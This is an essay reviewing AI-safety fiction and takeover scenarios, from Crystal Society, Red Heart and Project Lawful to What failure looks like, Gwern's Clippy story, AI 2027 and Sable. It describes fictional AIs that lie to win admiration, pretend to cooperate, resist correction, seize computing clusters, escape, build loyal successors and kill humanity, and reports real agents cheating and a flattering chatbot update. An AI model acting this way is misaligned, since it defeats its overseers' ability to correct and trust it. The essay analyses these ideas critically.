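Max Harms began *Crystal Society* in 2014 and published it in March 2016. According to his MIRI staff page, he joined the institute in 2017 and still works there as a researcher. In the novel, set in 2039, scientists have loaded an AI onto a crystal computer far too advanced for people to have made, and put the crystal in a robot called Socrates. They don't realise that the AI has split into several minds, each with a single goal. The narrator, Face, wants as much human esteem as she can get. Among her siblings, Growth wants power and Safety wants to survive. They bid for control of the robot's body with an internal currency, which they earn by doing one another favours.

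Harms told 80,000 Hours that when he started writing, people commonly assumed that one AI would get ahead and take over. He wanted to see what would happen with several. His AIs have almost nothing in common except a wish to leave the laboratory, which is the wish that would most alarm the scientists. Because they all share it, they can't be relied on to keep each other in check. Outside, Face could meet more people, Growth could acquire more, and nobody could switch Safety off.

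The point holds more generally. If the siblings make every deal that helps some of them and hurts none, they behave like a single optimizer with the goal

total = *a* × Face's score + *b* × Growth's score + *c* × Safety's score + …

where the weights depend on how strong a position each one bargains from. Nothing in the total stands for the scientists' welfare, so the group will neglect it just as one AI with a bad goal would. A sibling that cared about people would help only in proportion to its own weight. Real bargaining is less efficient than this, and siblings who plot against one another may waste effort or give themselves away, so a divided AI could still be somewhat easier to catch.

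Face, the narrator of Harms's *Crystal Society*, is an AI who lies to people in order to be admired. An essay can warn that an AI may behave well only because people are watching, but readers who spend more than 500 pages with Face may start hoping the scientists don't notice. Harms gives every sibling a motive for escape, which Yudkowsky had left out of *That Alien Message*. Face is still relevant because companies now train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and a system that learns to please its raters can learn to flatter them.

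Yudkowsky placed Harms's trilogy in "a very tiny subset of AI stories" that aren't stupid. In *Review of 'Crystal Society'*, shurain gave the first book five stars and noticed LessWrong's influence. Harms says a decent number of people have told him that his stories got them into AI safety. One reader commented on an essay of his that the trilogy was a major reason they became concerned about AI, and that it led them to Bostrom's work. As with HPMOR, these reports leave out readers who lost interest, because they don't write in.

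### A spy and an AI that hides nothing

Harms published *Red Heart*, a thriller about a proposal from his own research, on 3 November 2025. Chen Bai, an American spy posing as an expert on AI safety, gets a job in a secret Chinese government laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou. There he meets Yunna, the first AI with general human-level abilities. Her makers have trained her to be corrigible, or willing to let her operators correct her, change her or shut her down.

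Harms's plan, "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), makes corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that all it wants is for its operators to be able to correct it. Most safety plans instead treat corrigibility as a limit on an AI that also wants other things. An AI with no other goal has nothing else to protect, while one that also wants to cure cancer has a reason, as Prime Intellect does, to resist anyone who might change its goal.

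He distinguishes this from obedience with an example. An operator orders a shutdown without knowing that a spy in the server room is about to tamper with the machine. An obedient AI shuts down. A corrigible one warns the operator about the spy and then shuts down. (Yudkowsky puts a longer list of such principles into *Project Lawful*.)

Harms hopes that an almost corrigible AI would help its operators find and fix its remaining flaws. He also told 80,000 Hours that one of his greatest fears is that the AI will instead use any other goals it has as reasons to remove its corrigibility. Nobody has measured how much correction or resistance would change a flaw, but if each round of correction removed a fifth of it and the AI's resistance then made the remainder 10% larger, ten rounds would reduce the flaw to about 28% of its original size (0.88¹⁰). If resistance made the remainder 30% larger,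 the flaw would grow by nearly half over ten rounds (1.04¹⁰).

Yunna's honesty towards her principal, the person she answers to, drives the plot well. In *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, the reviewer Taylor Gordon Lunt describes a scene in which the hero says something embarrassing and asks Yunna not to pass it on. She tells him she will report both the remark and his request for secrecy. A technical paper would list this transparency as a desirable property, but in the novel it is a little shocking, because a friend wouldn't do it, and dangerous for a man whose job depends on secrets.

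Lunt liked Yunna but doubted that anyone could build her, since making an AI value corrigibility seems as hard as giving it any other value. A commenter replied that companies evidently know how to instil some goals, and that the parts of an AI that want corrigibility would work to overcome the rest. Lunt answered that this doesn't help until someone can make at least one part want it. Current AI models follow instructions and accept changes, which is some evidence for the commenter's view, but they would behave the same way if they had only learned that people reward this behavior. The novel can't settle the question because Harms decides what Yunna wants.

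He has suggested a way to test whether corrigibility is one clear idea. Researchers would give many people a short description of it, ask them how a corrigible agent would act in various situations, and see whether they agree. If their answers varied widely, he would count that against his plan.

Even a perfect Yunna would be only as good as the people she answers to. Peter McCluskey read *Red Heart* mainly for its treatment of corrigibility, which his *Book review* calls decent but too thin to replace technical writing. He was frustrated by how briefly Harms deals with an AI that answers to several people. The story suggests, without much argument, that we may have to give up on letting many people influence the leading AI. That is a big conclusion to leave in the background of a thriller, where a reader could absorb it without noticing.

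### What Harms wanted from it

Harms first planned a story about a Chinese spy in an American project, but found it boring because it was full of the Bay Area "nerds" he saw every day. He reversed the countries, which required him to read memoirs, history and fiction about China. He wrote the story partly to introduce people to his ideas in an easy way and partly to find out for himself what a corrigible AI would be like. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, argues for this second use of fiction writing and notes that philosophers who discuss fiction as a kind of thought experiment have mostly studied finished stories rather than the process of writing them.

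He also meant the book to criticize arms races, and worries that readers will take the opposite lesson from a story in which China secretly gets ahead. He told his interviewer that he knows of no Chinese project on that scale. When asked whether fiction might be too persuasive, he said he would rather readers think hard about these questions than reach his conclusions.

In an essay for the book's release, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, Harms explains why a novel can persuade people whom an argument wouldn't:

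- Detail makes a story feel true, although every added detail makes it less likely.
- Readers don't quarrel with a character as they would with an essayist.
- A thriller can hold someone's attention for 300 pages.
- The author can settle a disputed fact by decree and explore what follows.
- Jokes and excitement move more people than statistics do.

He admits that nearly all of this works equally well for falsehoods. In one embarrassing example, he boldly told a high-status stranger at a party that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World, a claim he had read in a science fiction novel a few years earlier. He suggests that authors point out what they are unsure of and let readers think about it before the plot gives an answer. That would have helped with the question of whom Yunna should obey.

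### Satire of the companies

Most of this fiction is about what an AI would do, but *The Company Man* (Tomás B., 2025) is about the sort of person who would build one. The narrator works on a short-form video app and gets promoted to The Project, which is training an AI to train better AIs. The people there have different reasons for taking part. Krishna, the chief researcher, wants to marry the resulting superintelligence. Arden Vox, the chief executive, founded The Project because Bostrom's work had worried him, then took ayahuasca in Peru and decided that all minds are one. Esther, an effective altruist, expects disaster and wants somebody sane to be involved. The narrator also expects disaster, but he owns shares and thinks a superintelligence might reward shareholders with galaxies.

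The narrator's calculation has the same form as Luthor's. Luthor multiplies a small chance by the lives of everyone on Earth. The narrator leaves out everyone else's death and multiplies a small chance by the stars he would own, a prize so large that almost any chance of it looks worth taking.

One morning he finds that the AI has given itself access to another computer cluster. He has a script that might shut everything down, and Esther reaches for the key. Vox tells her not to dare, her hand stops, and the power goes out. She says she stopped because she was so used to doing what she was told.

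The story was a great success on LessWrong, whose moderators promoted it, but it divided readers. One felt only disgust and had already known that such people would be unpleasant. Another replied that it portrayed in detail types of people who are usually only mentioned in passing, such as the insider who expects to be in the right place at the right time. Both have a point. Vox is very funny but wouldn't help much in predicting how a real chief executive would behave. Esther is more useful because people seriously defend her plan, and the story shows a weakness in it that doesn't depend on the jokes, which is that the years of obedience that earned her a place in the room also made her hesitate there.

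### Where the story and the lesson get in each other's way

A commenter on Harms's essay observed that fiction persuades best when it isn't openly teaching, and that many people complain about HPMOR because it teaches openly. *Red Heart* has a milder form of this problem. Harms needs his characters to discuss ethics and AI, so Bai has heartfelt philosophical talks with his Communist Party boss. When a commenter on Lunt's review said that the book misrepresents China, Harms replied that several Chinese readers had checked it before publication and found it broadly authentic, and he asked for details. Somebody then called the talks with the boss "actually insane" and suggested at least getting the two men drunk first. This critic may be right about the talks even if the book portrays the food and the offices accurately.

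Realism also has a drawback. McCluskey's biggest complaint was that Harms occasionally mentions how fast Yunna is improving, but almost never shows her trainers surprised by something new she can do. The story also takes longer than the characters' urgency suggests. McCluskey accepted that real evidence might be just as hard to read, and didn't want Harms to invent obvious breakthroughs. But Harms's restraint left him unsure how close the race was, which matters because the book is about arms races.

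Lunt's praise points to a conflict in the other direction. He thought ordinary readers would take AI risk more seriously after *Red Heart* than after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because Harms avoids things that put people off, such as bioweapons and boiling oceans. He also found the novel more believable than the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, because Yunna felt more like a difficult enemy whom the hero could in theory beat. A commenter objected that a real superintelligence would be beatable only in the sense that he himself could in theory beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and Lunt said he probably agreed.

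## Project Lawful and decision theory in fiction (2021–2023)

*Project Lawful*, which many readers call *planecrash*, teaches even more openly than HPMOR. Its hero lectures a class on logic, probability and bargaining for chapters at a time. Yudkowsky wrote it between 2021 and 2023 with a co-author who goes by lintamande. It is about 1.8 million words long, nearly three times the length of HPMOR, and is probably his fullest account of how rational agents should deal with one another.

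### A story in forum posts

The story is glowfic, told in thousands of short posts in forum threads. Each post appears beside the character's name, a portrait that matches the character's mood, and the author's username. Occasionally a post is only a portrait with a new expression. Writers call a reply a "tag", after the children's game. Yudkowsky, writing as Iarwain, plays the hero, Keltham. His co-author plays the heroine, Carissa Sevar, and most of the other characters in her country. Alicorn, who wrote *Luminosity*, and several others play smaller parts.

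Writing glowfic is close to playing a role-playing game. When Keltham tries a door, the other author decides whether it opens. Neither author can go back and revise, so a scene that a novelist would finish in a paragraph may take pages. According to a fan-made table of contents in Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash*, the first three parts total about 91,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel, and they end when Keltham has just reached lunch on his second day. Glowfic authors also put the same characters into one world after another. In a thread that Glowfic Wiki lists as "free will was a mistake", Carissa lands on a planet where you can create people to order.

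Keltham comes from dath ilan, an alternative Earth whose average citizen is roughly like Yudkowsky. It has a world government and holds an annual exercise in overthrowing it. It has also hidden its history, so hardly anyone knows what happened before the age of science. The dath ilani normally freeze their dead. In the side story *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, they worry about flying mainly because a crash may destroy the brain before it can be frozen.

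Keltham dies in a plane crash and wakes up in Golarion, the world of the role-playing game Pathfinder. Carissa, a military wizard, reports him to the government of her country, Cheliax. Cheliax serves Asmodeus, a god who values tyranny, slavery and pain, and its people usually go to Hell when they die. Keltham wants to start an industrial revolution, and Cheliax wants his science, so the government gives him a class of promising students and shows him a false, much kinder version of the country.

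Much of the comedy comes from true statements that the listener misunderstands. In an exchange quoted by TV Tropes, Carissa says they should put Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan so that he can collect the souls of its dead, who would otherwise cease to exist. Keltham thinks she is offering to save everybody and enthusiastically agrees.

### Twelve jellychips

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a prize, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Dath ilani children play for 12 jellychips, and both players consider 6 each fair.

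A responder who accepts anything will get offers of 1. One who rejects every offer below 6 gives the proposer a good reason to be fair, but wastes all 12 chips whenever the proposer offers 5. The older children teach a better rule, which is to accept a low offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the responder accepts an offer of *x* with probability *p*, the proposer expects *p* × (12 − *x*). To keep this below 6, the responder needs

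*p* < 6 ÷ (12 − *x*)

For an offer of 5, *p* must be just under 6/7. A proposer who tries to keep 7 then expects to get slightly less than 6, and would do better to offer half.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept at most this often | Proposer expects at most | Responder expects at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Always | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 86% | 6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 75% | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 67% | 6 | 2 |
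| 1 | 11 | 55% | 6 | 0.5 |

The rule is most useful when two people honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely believes that 7 and 5 is the right division, a responder who insists on 6 will never make a deal, while one who follows the children's rule will make one about six times in seven.

Real people behave a little like this. According to *Ultimatum Game*, experimental subjects almost always accept $5 out of $10 and reject lower offers more often the smaller they are. The subjects may simply be angry, but a reputation for anger also makes it unprofitable to offer them too little.

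But a responder who rejects 5 chips gives them up for nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard account, compares only what each choice would cause, so under it the responder should accept any offer above zero. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed an alternative called functional decision theory. An agent following it treats its choice as the output of a rule and picks the output that would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere somebody else predicts that rule.

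An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference. A traveler is dying in a desert, and a driver offers a ride to town for $10, to be paid on arrival. The driver can tell whether the traveler will pay. Once in town, the traveler gains nothing by paying, so a selfish follower of causal decision theory would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. A follower of functional decision theory would pay, so the driver takes them to town and they live. The same reasoning supports rejecting 5 chips if the proposer can predict the rejection. If the proposer is a stranger who knows nothing about the responder's rule, rejecting the offer only loses the responder the chips.

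The rule for answering unfair offers also doesn't define what is fair. Dath ilan uses the Shapley value, which gives each participant in a project the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible joining order. In a later version of the children's game, two players earn 12 chips by solving a puzzle that is harder for one of them, and a child proposes dividing the chips in proportion to effort. If one player's effort was worth 3 chips and the other's 1, that gives 9 and 3. A reader pointed out that the Shapley value gives 7 and 5. The players gained 8 chips after subtracting the value of their effort, and neither could have gained anything alone, so each gets 4 chips plus the value of their own effort.

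Another reader wrote a parody in which Cheliax gladly accepts Keltham's formula. If a project needs both Keltham and Cheliax, each is due half. But an old contract lets a devil veto the project, so the project needs the devil too, and everyone's share falls to a third. Many more devils turn out to have vetoes, and with 98 of them, Keltham would get 1%. The formula treats a partner who contributes something the same as one who has merely arranged to be in the way. Readers have since proposed other rules, including the ROSE value, which came out of an attempt to predict how the story would end.

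### Threats and things people would do anyway

Baseline, the language of dath ilan, has a word for threatening someone with harm you would have no reason to inflict if you knew they would refuse. The dath ilani never give in to such threats. The threats work only on people who yield, so nobody who understands this will bother to threaten someone who never does. The dath ilani would supposedly even let aliens destroy the universe rather than pay them five dollars not to.

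Whether a demand is a threat depends on what the other person would do if you were certain to refuse. A tenant who will move out unless the rent comes down, because there is a cheaper flat across the road, isn't making a threat, but a tenant who will smash the windows unless the rent comes down is.

The end of *Project Lawful* depends on this test. Keltham discovers what Cheliax is and decides that he would honestly rather destroy the world than leave it as it is, with so many people in Hell for ever. He turns himself into a minor god, uses physics that nobody else in Golarion knows to build weapons that could end the world, and tells the other gods what he wants. Nethys, the god of knowledge, hopes that Keltham will succeed but would never destroy the world himself. With some invented scores, their positions look like this:

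| | World as it is | World destroyed | World reformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keltham | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nethys | 5 | 0 | 10 |

If the gods refuse, Keltham will go ahead, because 0 is better than −10. His demand is therefore not a threat in the Baseline sense, and the gods can negotiate. The same demand from Nethys would be a threat, because he would lose by carrying it out. Nethys can't help Keltham much either, since the gods would then treat Keltham as his pawn and refuse. The gods end up closing Hell and letting mortals develop technology.

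The plot is ingenious, but the rule it illustrates has an unpleasant consequence. Anyone who sincerely prefers ruin to the status quo gets concessions, whether their reasons are good or bad. Keltham's reasons are good, but a fanatic who would rather see the world destroyed than tolerate heretics would get concessions too, while a reasonable person who only moderately dislikes the status quo would get nothing. The rule also gives people a motive to cultivate extreme preferences, or to send someone who has them. Golarion's gods can guard against this because they can check one another's motives.

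Many readers have found it hard to distinguish threats from other demands. By the test above, the responder who rejects 5 chips is making a threat, because they would rather have 5 than none and reject them only because of the effect on the proposer. Yudkowsky once answered a similar objection by comparing two ways to pressure somebody who values their life at $1 billion. One is a 10% chance of refusing them a trade worth $1 million, and the other is a 0.01% chance of shooting them. Both cost them $100,000 on average. He agreed that the impact was the same but said the decision theory was different.

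The natural defense of this is that a refused trade leaves people where they would have been if they had never met you, while a bullet leaves them much worse off. But that defense depends on the starting point, which the two sides often dispute. In the 1950s the United States promised massive retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. Americans could call this deterrence because they regarded a free West Berlin as the starting point. The Soviets could regard it as a threat, and by Keltham's rule they should then have ignored it. Speeding fines raise the same problem, because a state imposes them mainly to influence drivers.

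Keltham himself applies the rule too widely. When he learns that Chelish teachers punish their students, he argues that you should fight someone who threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, even though a broken arm is worse than losing your shoes. One reader took the scene as a joke at Keltham's expense. Keltham grew up among people who had worked hard to make this good advice, and he hasn't taken into account that he now lives somewhere else.

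The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the theory underneath. He says that functional decision theory gives "insane recommendations" in several standard cases, including blackmail. By the time the blackmailer's letter arrives, it is too late to be someone whom nobody blackmails, so if paying is cheap and exposure would ruin you, refusing looks perverse. Yudkowsky's side can reply that people who refuse get fewer letters. That is a good reason to become such a person, but the dispute is about whether it is also a reason to refuse this letter. Schwarz also asks why the theory makes agents suppose a mathematical falsehood, namely that their own decision rule gives an answer it doesn't give. They could suppose something ordinary instead, such as being the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. (Some critics of the community also blame decision theory of this kind for real harm to people.)

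### What "Lawful" means

In Pathfinder, a Lawful character keeps promises and respects order, and can be either Good or Evil. Keltham uses the word for what he believes is one mathematical structure behind all sound thinking. It has four parts, and each comes with an argument that people who break it lose something for nothing:

- **Validity.** If you reason validly from true statements, you never reach a false one.
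- **Probability.** Someone who thinks that rain is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely will pay 60 cents each for two tickets, of which exactly one will pay a dollar.
- **Utility.** Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a cent for each swap and end up with the drink they started with.
- **Coordination.** Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma do worse than if both had cooperated.

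"Lawful" describes Asmodeus as well as Keltham. A god can keep every contract and reason flawlessly about how to torture people, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis.

The first three parts rest on well-known theorems, though people disagree about how much those theorems require of someone who never meets a bookmaker able to exploit them. The fourth has no comparable theorem, because what you should do depends on what others will do. A passage reproduced on the *Decision theory* page of a fan wiki defends using the ultimatum game to advise voters whom a party takes for granted, but it relies on results that, in its words, "seem like they ought to be proven someday". So Keltham is teaching an attractive conjecture as settled when he says that all four parts belong to one structure.

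Dath ilan's politics show how much coordination requires of people. If a tyranny arose there, everybody would wait for some obvious date, such as the next solar eclipse, and rebel together. A reader asked why the tyrant wouldn't also anticipate the date. Another replied that armies often can't stop a whole population and that the soldiers tend to join the rebellion.

### The Basement of the World

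In June 2022 Yudkowsky challenged LessWrong readers to list the principles behind a corrigible AI better than he could, before he posted his own list. He was spending an afternoon writing his, as a reply of about 2,200 words for *Project Lawful*. He had recently published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and a popular comment had claimed that many other people could have written it.

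*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* lists fifteen working principles from the Basement of the World, dath ilan's secret project to study how to build a limited AI, called the Thing, in an emergency. The project has worked out the theory so that it could build one quickly, but has decided not to build one in advance.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unpersonhood | The Thing has no conscious experiences, because it would be wrong to treat a conscious being this way |
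| Taskishness | Its task has limits in time, space, knowledge and effort |
| Mild optimization | It stops at the first solution that is good enough |
| Bounded utilities and probabilities | No outcome counts as vastly better or worse than ordinary ones, and it doesn't plan around chances below about one in a million |
| Low impact | It changes little beyond what the task itself has to change |
| Myopia | Each stage of the work looks only a short way ahead |
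| Separate questioners | The parts that check plans for safety don't help to design them |
| Conservatism | It never uses a special banana where an ordinary one will do |
| Conceptual legibility | It thinks in concepts that its operators can follow |
| Operator-looping | People do the crucial thinking themselves where they can |
| Whitelisting | Its builders specify what it may do and leave out everything else |
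| Abortability | It has an off switch, and so does everything it makes or plans |
| Behaviorism | It doesn't model other minds in detail |
| Design-space separation | No small fault could turn it into a machine that wants the worst possible outcome |
| Domaining | It learns only what the task needs and keeps subjects apart |

The running example is the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron and floods the workshop. An off switch on the broom is little use if the broom has animated other brooms that lack one. The ban on modelling minds is less obvious, but a machine that imagines a hostile intelligence in detail might start responding to its demands, and the imagined mind might itself be conscious.

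In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky had written that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. The Thing's builders attempt a much smaller wish by limiting the machine rather than perfecting the wish. The list includes a warning against giving a hastily built machine people's true values, because a single flipped sign would make it pursue what they hate most.

Several of the principles are easier to state than to build, and the story includes this caveat about low impact. A machine told to change as little as possible might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, because a longer life would change more. A taskish machine with a time limit is much more straightforward to build.

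Some replies to Yudkowsky's challenge suggested tripwires, a penalty for every step of reasoning, and an AI whose final goal is to stop existing. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* expands one researcher's reply into an essay. The strongest objection was that a list is the wrong place to start. One commenter argued that corrigibility may be a natural category among the plans that people rate highly. Doing a job well earns a high rating, and so does deceiving the raters completely, but a half-successful deception gets caught and earns a low one. If a wide gap of low-rated plans separates the honest plans from the successful deceptions, an AI could learn the difference without a list. Another commenter doubted that the gap would survive with so many possible plans, because a single path around it would be enough.

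A sixteenth principle in the list comes close to this idea. The builders might make an AI that understands corrigibility as a single concept and adds whatever they forgot. The people of dath ilan think this is too difficult to attempt in a hurry. Harms's plan in *Red Heart*, an AI whose only goal is corrigibility, depends on something very similar.

The story also shows corrigibility from the servant's side. Golarion's gods are superintelligent but can send their followers very little instruction, so the priests of Asmodeus have to work out how to let him steer them. Cheliax's high priestess, Aspexia Rugatonn, is frustrated that hardly anyone else understands how to do this, and she shows real emotion only when somebody finally explains it as well as she could. The scene is funny and rather touching, though her service to an evil god makes it less so.

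Dath ilan's secrecy looks like a sensible response to AI because the rest of its society makes secrecy safe. A world government can stop rival projects, and an order of rationalists called the Keepers, whom everyone can trust, guards the dangerous knowledge. A society without such people would have to trust whoever ran the Basement not to use that knowledge for themselves, and its citizens couldn't object to a policy they had never heard of.

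### Few readers to the end

At 250 words a minute, *Project Lawful* takes about 120 hours to read. One admirer finished it in a month and a half at roughly three hours a day and didn't wish it were shorter, but he seems to be unusual. Another reader, who had spent sixteen months podcasting about a different serial of 1.6 million words, gave up on this one after 200,000 words. He found the mathematics interesting but thought he had read only about 25,000 words' worth of plot. Several people who loved the whole story think a good editor could cut it to a third of its length.

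The content also makes the book unsuitable to give to some readers, such as sixteen-year-old olympiad winners. The warning on Glowfic Wiki covers torture, abuse and "approximately every other way in which people can wrong one another". Yudkowsky told readers that the book was even less suitable for children than HPMOR, and that some of its sexual cruelty is meant to make characters do Evil and so end up in Hell. The sexual content serves the plot, because Cheliax uses sex to corrupt Keltham.

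Fans have tried to spread the ideas through e-books, a full-cast audiobook with AI voices and a read-along podcast called *It Makes Sense If You Understand Decision Theory*. A LessWrong user asked people to turn the lessons into ordinary essays, with a $300 bounty for any that earned 100 karma. One reader who wrote two such essays said they got little attention. The most successful attempt was a review from the end of 2024 that explained Yudkowsky's philosophy and largely ignored the plot. LessWrong e-mailed it to 30,000 people, about half of whom typically open such messages, so it may well have reached more readers than the later volumes of the story.

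One reader said the story had taught them why honesty and trustworthiness make sense, so they could now better explain when to follow a moral rule. Another said it made them think for the first time about how to understand a civilisation from scratch, though they disliked how much of the book consists of characters analysing each other's lies. A third thought readers could learn more from the plot than from the lectures, especially about AI. Cheliax reads its people's minds and punishes disloyal thoughts, so they learn not to think them and become worse at thinking. This makes it easy to see why training an AI to have reassuring thoughts might leave its builders knowing less about it.

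Other readers became more certain that Keltham was wrong, particularly about threats. The 2024 reviewer, who greatly admired the book, conceded that its world suits Yudkowsky's theories unusually well. Keltham wins because every god understands decision theory and can verify that he means what he says. A person who tries the same thing on an employer cannot assume that the employer can do either.

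## Takeover stories and scenarios (2019–2026)

The superintelligences in *Project Lawful* already run the world and mostly keep their contracts. From 2019, other writers wrote short, concrete stories about how AI systems might gain power over people in the first place. These takeover vignettes have thin characters and little dialogue. But their writers meant them partly as forecasts, so readers can eventually check them against events, which isn't possible with *Friendship is Optimal*.

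### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers two alternatives to the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that picture.

In the first scenario, machine learning becomes extremely good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but improves much less at helping Bob work out whether he should. Companies, police forces and legislatures use it, and their numbers improve. Then the numbers stop reflecting what they were meant to track. The police, for example, reduce complaints by suppressing them. People notice and patch the measures until the system is too complicated to patch without more AI, which people have to train on more measures. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. There may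 never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the second story, training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because good scores bring it influence. Testing harder for niceness then rewards systems for seeming nice. These systems stay useful for years, until a war or a serious cyberattack sets off more failures than people can recover from, and then they stop cooperating.

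Good evidence supports the early steps of the first story. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But OpenAI noticed the problem within days, which fits Christiano's prediction that patching works for a while, and nobody has yet seen patching stop working.

The second story has less support. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. One reason to expect them is that influence is useful for a wide variety of goals. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right aims before it is clever enough to fake them. The collapse at the end has a partial precedent in July 2024, when one faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In that case, people could repair the computers because nothing was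 working to prevent the repairs.

One researcher complained that Christiano's phrasing led readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies. By the time of such a takeover, any army worth having would be robotic, so in a conflict AI would have military force that people couldn't resist. Christiano does mention generals whose orders nobody obeys, but readers can easily miss that sentence.

### Writing one year at a time

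Christiano gave no dates and hardly any numbers. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wanted a story that stated world GDP for every year until AI transformed everything. He said he couldn't write a consistent and plausible one unless the change was ridiculously fast.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held an online workshop for writing such stories on 25 and 26 June 2021. According to the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, participants needed neither literary merit nor realistic views, and could come just to criticise. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes the method as writing a draft, asking for comments on its realism, revising it, and repeating until few complaints remain. The group wanted to check that abstract views about AI, including the safe futures people proposed, had at least one plausible concrete version.

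Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote the workshop's best-known story, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote what would follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He explains that most authors instead choose an ending and arrange the events to reach it.

Writing a scenario year by year exposes gaps that a general prediction, such as "AI companies will keep building bigger models," can hide, because each year has to follow from the one before. Kokotajlo's 2023 has models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and use a good part of Nvidia's chip output, so his 2024 needs either new factories or a pause in growth, and he included both. He often kept events he found implausible because he couldn't think of better ones. Criticism also helped. He corrected a claim that most Americans get their news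 from sites such as Twitter and Reddit after Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that he had overlooked people over forty.

Kokotajlo drafted a 2027 section of his scenario but never published it, because AI takes over in it and he found takeover confusing to write about. He later noted that many people who expected advanced AI to be twenty or more years away had read his 2026 section and thought it seemed about right. He thought they hadn't noticed that a world with those AI abilities would be very close to a takeover. If he had published the 2027 section, they could still have disagreed with it, but they would have had to say what would prevent a takeover that soon.

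Even when the method is used carefully, an early mistake affects every later year, and a writer who always picks the most likely next event produces a future with unusually few surprises.

### One night in a training run

Gwern's story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) covers a week instead of five years. Gwern wanted to show a very fast takeover using only kinds of machine learning already known at the time, and he linked the story's events to research papers.

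A tired researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. The run is just small enough to avoid an international reporting rule. At three in the morning, with nobody watching, the system works out that it is an agent in a world and that its reward is a piece of software. It then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy and gives a probability of one in 100,000 to the idea that it is Clippy itself. Clippy could seize control of its own reward for ever, and that prize is so large that even a tiny chance of it changes what the system does. (What such stories do to real language models is a separate question.)

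The system gets onto the internet, steals money and computing power, turns people against one another, and trains a much better version of itself. Nobody has noticed its escape, but it can't tell that, and it hurries because waiting would be fatal if someone had. A government laboratory has a powerful AI under careful human supervision, and in a report it tells the managers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority to do that, so they run the report again to check it.

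| Link in Gwern's story | Support by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A system pursues its score in ways its makers didn't intend | Strong, from many tests |
| It leaves its test environment to do so | Yes, since July 2026 |
| One ordinary run suddenly produces far greater ability than its neighbours | None |
| The system spreads to a billion devices and improves itself within days | None |
| People who see the warning are too slow to act on it | Some, from ordinary disasters |

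The story's unsupported steps are the ones that make it move so fast. One reader asked why, if an ordinary run could do this, slightly cruder systems hadn't already taken over. In the story, the difference is luck and a small improvement that compounds. That could happen once, but the story gives no reason to expect it.

### The scenarios of 2025

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), a company uses its AI to build a far stronger one, U3. Researchers can't read U3's thoughts and worry about its aims, but they continue because they are competing with other companies and countries. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly gains control of the company's computers.

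Two months later, Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*. Manuel, who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it the best-researched scenario of its kind that he knew. *AI 2027* draws on trends, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By late 2027, its system Agent-4 does this research better than people can, and the staff find evidence that it is working against them.

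*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and humanity is dead within a few years. In the other, OpenBrain locks Agent-4 down and builds systems it can understand, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

| Link in *AI 2027* | Support by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies use AI to speed up AI research | Strong |
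| The research becomes several times faster | Some, mostly from the companies themselves |
| Training leaves an AI with lasting goals of its own | Weak: agents have cheated and broken rules, mostly for the sake of the task in front of them |
| The company sees the danger and continues because of the race | Mixed |
| The AI builds a successor that is loyal to it | None |
| The successor wins governments' trust and then kills everyone | None |

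Anthropic gave evidence on the first two links in September 2026, when it said that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Those figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The evidence on the fourth link is mixed. OpenAI paused some of its training twice that summer and autumn after its agents misbehaved, and it shelved the release of a new model. OpenBrain does none of this in the race ending. But OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and OpenBrain faces a much closer rival and evidence that is harder to interpret.

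The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the MIRI book whose parables appeared earlier, is also a takeover story. A company lets its new AI, Sable, work overnight on famous mathematics problems, and Sable uses the time to plan. It later escapes, makes money, and secretly causes a plague that leaves survivors with cancer. People then give it more and more computing power because they need its cures. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would go this way. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger player, where you can predict that you will lose without knowing the moves.

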